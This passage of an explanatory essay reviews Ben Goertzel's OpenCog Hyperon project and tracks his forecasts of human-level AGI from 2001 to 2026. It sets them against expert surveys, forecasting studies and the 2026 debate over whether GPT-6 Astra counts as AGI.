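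His claims for the system had grown by then. A conference paper that August, *OpenCog Hyperon* (2025), was subtitled "A Practical Path to Beneficial AGI and ASI" (artificial superintelligence). MEXC's *SingularityNET Reveals Unified Framework for AGI With Hyperon and PRIMUS* (2025) describes a later white paper in which Goertzel combined Hyperon with a cognitive architecture called PRIMUS. PRIMUS manages goals and looks for patterns, while symbolic reasoning and neural learning share the Atomspace. Goertzel said in a promotional interview with DL Research, *SingularityNET CEO on the ASI Alliance and the future of decentralised AGI*, that the alpha turned AGI architecture into something developers could deploy. Working systems built with Hyperon would be better evidence than these claims about its potential.

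The closest thing to such evidence is OmegaCLAW, a prototype assistant that Goertzel described to Shapira. It combines a large language model with a long-term memory in the Atomspace, and the part that directs its actions is only about 200 lines of MeTTa. It remembers its users and its past mistakes, and it can rewrite its code during a conversation. It has sometimes broken itself this way, so the developers now have it test each change on a copy first.

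Goertzel said the combination gave "more than the sum of the parts, at least subjectively", which is what he had hoped for from cognitive synergy. He said the advantage did not necessarily show up on benchmarks. The language model supplies much of the ability, so a fair test would compare the same model's performance on the same tasks with an ordinary memory and with Hyperon's. He planned a product version for the end of summer 2026.

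### What more money could have bought

Neither proposal received the sum it required, so neither timetable was properly tested. Goertzel had named the amounts beforehand, which makes this a stronger defence than the usual complaint about funding. The record of a team of six building toy robots is weak evidence of what 80 people with a single goal could have done. With more money, the developers might also have found the faults in the old software years earlier and had time to replace it.

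The rewrite weakens the defence, though. In 2013 Goertzel thought OpenCog could run on 500 to 1,000 servers with significant enhancement "within its current architecture". He assigned this to one team of five and called it engineering rather than AI work. Seven years later, developers who knew the code wanted to start again. In 2026 Goertzel said his team had spent the last three years building a scalable infrastructure, which now "basically works", and was still moving two decades of prototypes onto it. Scaling had been a small part of the 2013 budget, but it took several years and had to come before most of the other work.

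So the software design was an obstacle, and a funder who paid for the 2013 plan would probably have run into it. It is less clear whether CogPrime was also an obstacle. Goertzel and colleagues wrote that Hyperon rests on the same core theories as its predecessor, so they did not rebuild the system out of lost faith in those theories, but they had not confirmed them either. Goertzel recalled in the 2023 paper that when his first programs disappointed him in the early 1990s, he wondered whether they were too small or whether there was "some fundamental problem with the approach". His later work on Webmind, Novamente and OpenCog did not settle the question. If Hyperon is as scalable as he says, its developers can finally run the old components together on large problems, and if these still get stuck, it will be much harder to blame the underlying software.

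## Ben Goertzel's forecasts of human-level AI, 2001 to 2026

OpenCog's roadmap and the two funding proposals gave dates for one team's work. Goertzel has also said when he expects human-level AGI or the Singularity, in talks, articles and interviews over 25 years. The Singularity is the period of very fast change that he thinks will begin once AI can improve itself beyond human ability.

| When | Forecast | Condition | Date | Horizon | Outcome by December 2026 |
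|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2001 | A version of Webmind that rivals humans | New funding for the team | About 2005 | About 4 years | Not built; the successor company lived largely on contract work |
| 2006 | Singularity | "If we really tried" | 2016 | 10 years | Did not happen |
| 2007 | Singularity | "If we really, really try" | 2016 | 9 years | Did not happen |
| 2009 | Singularity | As in 2006 | 2016 | 7 years | Did not happen |
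| 2010 | AGI | Real effort | 2020 | 10 years | Did not happen |
| 2014 (essay of 2010 reissued) | AGI | Real effort | 2024, if read as new | 10 years | Did not happen |
| 2023 | Human-level AGI | Described as an "opportunity" | 2026–2033 | 3–10 years | Open |
| March 2024 | Human-level AGI | None | 2029–30; 2027 possible | 5–6 years | Open |
| Late 2024 | Human-level AGI | None | 2027–2029 | 3–5 years | Open |
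| January 2026 | Human-level AGI | None | 2027–28 | 1–2 years | Open |
| Mid-2026 | Human-level AGI | None | 2029; range 2027–2032 | About 3 years | Open |

### From 2005 to 2029

In April 2001, just after Webmind closed, Goertzel wrote that with new funding his team could finish a first version of its AI in 18 to 24 months. This version would hold intelligent conversations and learn from experience, but be "significantly stupider than humans overall". A version that could compete with humans might follow a couple of years later. The team had no test of its system's intelligence, so it is unclear how anyone would have recognised that version. Goertzel saw no evidence that anyone else had a serious and comprehensive design for a digital mind, so his forecast for his own project was in effect his forecast for the field.

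His next three dates all point to 2016. *The New Atlantis*, in its live coverage of the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI, noted that Goertzel had called a 2006 talk "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity" and now said he had seven years left. The *Comprehensive List of All Singularity Summit Talks and Video Links* gives the title of his 2007 Summit talk as "Nine Years to a Positive Singularity—If We Really, Really Try".

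When Shapira raised the 2007 talk in the 2026 interview, Goertzel remembered its title as "Human Level AGI in 10 Years If We Really, Really Try". He gave several talks around that time and may have been thinking of another one. The difference matters because the Singularity is a larger event than human-level AGI and would come later. Goertzel told Shapira that he expects AI to become significantly superhuman six to twelve months after it reaches human level, and far superhuman one or two years after that. If he assumed a similar gap in 2006, a Singularity in 2016 implied human-level AGI by about 2013 or 2014.

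Between 2006 and 2009, Goertzel's estimate of the time left until human-level AI fell from ten years to seven, which is consistent with keeping the same target date. In a 2010 essay he again gave ten years, and he reissued the essay in 2014 with the number unchanged. A reissue is not quite a new forecast, but a reader in 2014 would have taken it to mean 2024.

His forecasts have varied less since then. In a talk on 1 March 2024, covered in Live Science's *AI singularity may come in 2027 with artificial 'super intelligence'*, he said human-level AGI was plausible within "three to eight years" and most likely in 2029 or 2030. Later that year, in TechRadar's *Well the end of aging and death wouldn't be bad*, he said it would take three to five years. Goertzel (2026), in *Nine Predictions for AI in 2026, from the Father of AGI*, gave 2027–28 as his best guess and called AGI during 2026 "possible,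 not probable". By the middle of that year, speaking with Shapira, he had returned to 2029, but said AGI might arrive in 2027 or slip to 2032.

His date moved later during months of very fast progress, which is slightly odd. But the change is small, and Shapira had asked him specifically about 2029, the year the futurist Ray Kurzweil has long predicted for human-level AI.

### "If we really, really try"

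*How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) points out that a prediction with more caveats is more likely to be true but rules out fewer possible futures. Goertzel's condition has this effect on his forecast. "The Singularity will come by 2016" would be wrong if 2017 arrived without one, while "Ten years if we really try" would be wrong only if people tried hard for ten years and failed.

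It is also unclear when the ten years were supposed to begin. If they were to begin only once people were really trying, and nobody was, the forecast should have stayed at ten years. Goertzel instead counted down to nine and then seven, which makes sense only if the effort was already under way. His return to ten years in 2010 fits the reading that it had not yet begun.

He may have had two forecasts in mind: 2029 as the date he expected, and 2016 as the date he thought possible with a great effort. He told Shapira that he had agreed with Kurzweil about 2029 when Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* came out in 2005. The two forecasts are compatible, but his titles gave audiences only the earlier date.

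Shapira suggested that Goertzel had been about a decade too early, and that perhaps "we didn't try hard enough". "The species certainly didn't," Goertzel replied. He said the people who controlled the resources were unwilling to make a serious attempt until ChatGPT appeared, but now trillion-dollar companies are working on AGI and governments are making policy for it. Shapira accepted the point, and effort has certainly increased.

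It is unclear how much effort would have counted as "really trying". Goertzel's 2013 proposal asked for about $9 million a year to reach adult-level AGI, while a survey he co-wrote in 2009 asked experts to imagine funding of $100 billion a year. The second figure is about 11,000 times the first, but either could have fit the description.

By the lower standard, people were trying well before ChatGPT. Demis Hassabis spoke at the 2010 Summit on what the *Comprehensive List* records as "a new approach to AGI", and in the same year he co-founded DeepMind to build it. Google bought the company in 2014. OpenAI began in 2015 with pledges of $1 billion. Neither had built human-level AGI by 2020. Goertzel could answer that they were following the wrong designs, or that the work of two companies is not an effort by the whole species. Both answers are reasonable, but they add requirements that were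 not in the original condition.

Computing power is a further difficulty. In 2001 Goertzel thought that hardware was, for the first time, "barely adequate" for a comprehensive AI system. In 2026 he endorsed Kurzweil's argument that human-level AI becomes possible as available computing power approaches that of the brain, around 2029. If Kurzweil is right, extra work on software in 2006 would probably have been limited by the hardware. Goertzel answered that people could also have made much better chips if they had really tried. That might be true, but it would have taken far more effort than hiring programmers.

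If serious effort began with ChatGPT in November 2022, the claim's ten years end in November 2032, which is also the end of Goertzel's current range. If the companies keep spending at this rate and still have no human-level AGI by then, he will have been wrong. Success would show that ten years were enough with the chips and data of the 2020s, but it would be only weak evidence about what was possible in 2006.

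### The date and the route

Goertzel's recent dates are forecasts for the field. He thinks large language models (LLMs), the systems behind ChatGPT, can be a valuable part of an AGI but are not enough on their own. In August 2025, according to TechRadar's *GPT‑5 Pro is brilliant, but it's still nowhere near real AGI*, he praised OpenAI's model as "a remarkable technical achievement" but said it was not AGI. In January 2026 he wrote that scaling LLMs further "likely won't" produce the breakthrough.

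His reasons, he told Shapira, were that LLMs are bad at checking their ideas against reality, have poor long-term memory, and mostly recombine what they were trained on. They also stop learning once a company has trained them and frozen their weights. Companies freeze the weights partly because further training tends to make a model lose what it learned before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. People learn and think at the same time, and Goertzel believes an AGI must too. He would use an LLM as a "knowledge oracle" that some other system consults.

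Goertzel's claim that LLMs alone will not reach human-level AI is hard to test, because the leading products already combine LLMs with a lot of other software. He pointed out that AI systems for mathematics pair an LLM with a program that checks proofs, and that Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, has about 600,000 lines of software around its model. If a system like that became an AGI, he could still say that the LLM had not done it alone. His narrower claim, that a model with frozen weights will not become an AGI, is a better one to judge him by.

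Goertzel could be right about 2029 even if he is wrong about the method. He told Shapira that scaling up LLMs and combining them with other techniques were both consistent with Kurzweil's 2029 forecast. He also said he thought his own group could build human-level AI before the big companies and the Chinese government. OpenCog's record, including the missed date of 2019–2021, gives little reason to believe that his group could be first.

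In the March 2024 talk, Goertzel gave three kinds of evidence for his date: Kurzweil's extrapolations, the rapid improvement of LLMs, and his own work on Hyperon. Steven Novella, a neurologist who writes about science and scepticism and called himself a non-expert on AI, responded in The NESS's *Is the AI Singularity Coming?* (2024). He treated the first two as one argument from recent growth, and objected that growth often stops. Airliners are no faster than they were 50 years ago, and the hydrogen economy that people expected 20 years ago never came. He found Hyperon the most persuasive because it was at least a specific approach, but said nobody knows whether many narrow systems joined together will become a general intelligence or just run side by side. His own guess was 20 to 30 years, or 2044 to 2054.

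Novella had a point about the LLMs, since someone who thinks they are only one component can't treat their progress as progress towards the whole. He was probably too generous about Hyperon, because developers tend to be overconfident about their own projects and this one had a long history of delay. His comparison with airliners was a fair warning in 2024, but AI did not stall in the next two years, and his guess now looks too late.

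Novella also criticized Goertzel's remark that he "could be wrong" and that AGI might need a quantum computer with a million qubits, calling it "a pretty damning admission". That seems harsh, since forecasters should admit such possibilities. The remark would have been even more useful if Goertzel had said how likely he thought this one was.

### What other forecasters expected

In March 2009, the year Goertzel said he had seven years left, he and two colleagues asked 21 people at AGI-09, a conference for general AI researchers, when AI would reach four milestones. These were passing the Turing test by conversing well enough to be taken for a human, matching a child in the third year of primary school, doing Nobel-quality science, and surpassing humans. Eleven of the respondents were academics, including six PhD students, and all but four were doing AI research (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel,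 2010, *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*).

AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* (2014) reports median estimates of a 10 per cent chance that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2020, a 50 per cent chance by 2040 and a 90 per cent chance by 2075. Goertzel's date for the whole Singularity was four years before the earliest of these dates. AI Impacts also warned that people who attend such a conference are probably unusually optimistic. Goertzel was optimistic even compared with them, though his date assumed a great effort and theirs did not.

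The survey also tested that assumption. Participants considered how $100 billion a year for AGI research would change their answers, although a typing error gave some of them $1 billion instead. Their dates moved by only a few years. Some thought that progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs by a few dedicated people, and others thought that so much money would distract researchers or go to the wrong projects. *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) reports particular scepticism about concentrating the money on a few approaches. If these experts were right, trying harder, at least by spending more, would not have moved the date from 2029 to 2016. They had little to gain from this view, since they would have been among the first to benefit from the money.

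The participants agreed that superhuman AI would not come before the other milestones, but disagreed on the order of the rest. One thought Nobel-quality science might be easier than the Turing test, because a machine would have to hide its superior abilities to pass as human. Another anticipated the current argument about LLMs, 13 years before ChatGPT, by suggesting that advances in language processing might let AI pass a third-grade exam without being as intelligent as a third-grade child.

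Other researchers were much more pessimistic. At a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of AI, 41 per cent of those polled said it would take more than 50 years for computers to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, and another 41 per cent said it would never happen. If human-level AGI arrives in 2029, Goertzel's forecast of 2016 will have been 13 years too early, and forecasts of later than 2056 will have been at least 27 years too late.

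Armstrong and Sotala used a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI, and they reduced each to a single year. About a third of the experts (21 of 62) and 13 of the 33 non-experts put it 16 to 25 years ahead. The 15 predictions that had already failed had similar horizons. Armstrong and Sotala found no sign that experts had any special skill, which is unsurprising because forecasters in this field wait decades to learn whether they were right.

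Goertzel's ten-year forecast was bolder than this pattern, and he deserves some credit for naming dates that would pass while he was still working. But Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished "grind", which takes work and money, from insight, which is much harder to schedule. When Goertzel said "if we really, really try", he assumed that only grind remained. He still more or less believes this. He told Shapira that the necessary ideas already exist and researchers mainly need to combine them. Armstrong and Sotala would accept such a forecast only if the forecaster had first made a good case that no new insight was necessary.

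Their study could count failures but not successes, because nobody had built human-level AI. The study is a good reason to give wide ranges, but not to assume that AI will always arrive later than people say. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, checked 18 months of forecasts and found that most had underestimated progress. Superforecasters, people with excellent records in predicting world events, underestimated it the most, along with the general public. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

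The largest surprise came in mathematics. In December 2024, the median respondent in a survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers expected that around 2054 AI would solve a problem on the level of the seven Millennium Prize problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize. Todd had given this a 7 per cent chance of happening by the end of 2027, an estimate he now calls "woefully off". In September 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had generated a proposed solution to one of the seven, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. Todd wrote in October that AI seemed to have solved the problem, though formal validation could take several years. He also wrote that AI had solved hundreds of other open problems.

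Goertzel did better here, having predicted in January that AI would contribute to long-unsolved problems during 2026, "possibly including progress" on the Millennium problems. He gave no probability for this prediction, and most of his others for the year were too vague to score, but he was right about the direction and the timing. Todd's results do not vindicate the forecasts for 2016, because Todd was scoring test results and company revenues over a short period of unusually fast progress. But they make a forecast of 2029 look much less extravagant than it would have in 2012.

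### GPT-6 Astra and the definition of AGI

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he personally believed the company had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Three days later Jensen Huang, head of the chip company NVIDIA, wrote that "AGI has arrived". The AI researcher Gary Marcus, quoted in Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, complained that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions". Forrester itself held that AGI had arrived in a barely competent form, and accused the sceptics of raising the standard for AGI towards superintelligence.

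The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) assessed Astra against tests that researchers had proposed over the years. Goertzel leads the society, so it is not neutral, but its evaluation relied largely on other people's tests and measurements. One of the tests was ARC-AGI-3, in which an AI must explore unfamiliar environments and work out the goal without instructions. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard software and 99.9 per cent with software that preserved its reasoning between steps. It needed fewer actions than the median human on 96 per cent of the levels.

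ACS's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here* reported that ARC Prize, which runs the test, said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI. On other tests, Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of difficult mathematics problems, but 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench. The society found no published results for Astra on some of the abilities that researchers have proposed as part of general intelligence. It also refused to credit Astra with the proposed Navier–Stokes proof, because a stronger internal model had generated it and OpenAI had used Astra only to formalise and verify it.

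The AGI Society concluded that no generally accepted test for AGI exists. Proposed tests include making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen and holding down ordinary jobs, as well as the text chat and the robot student that Goertzel and Wigmore mentioned in 2011. Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage proposed ten very different tasks and would take success at eight as strong evidence. Goertzel's objections to LLMs, from a few months before Astra's release, imply another standard, that an AI must keep learning after its training without forgetting what it knew. High scores on fixed tests would not show that it could do this.

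If Astra counts as human-level AGI, Goertzel's March 2024 estimate of 2029–30 was about three years too late, and even 2027, which he called "possible", was too late. His forecasts over the previous two decades had been too early. If Astra does not count, his forecasts from 2023 onwards are still open, and the earliest date he considered likeliest, 2027, begins in a month.
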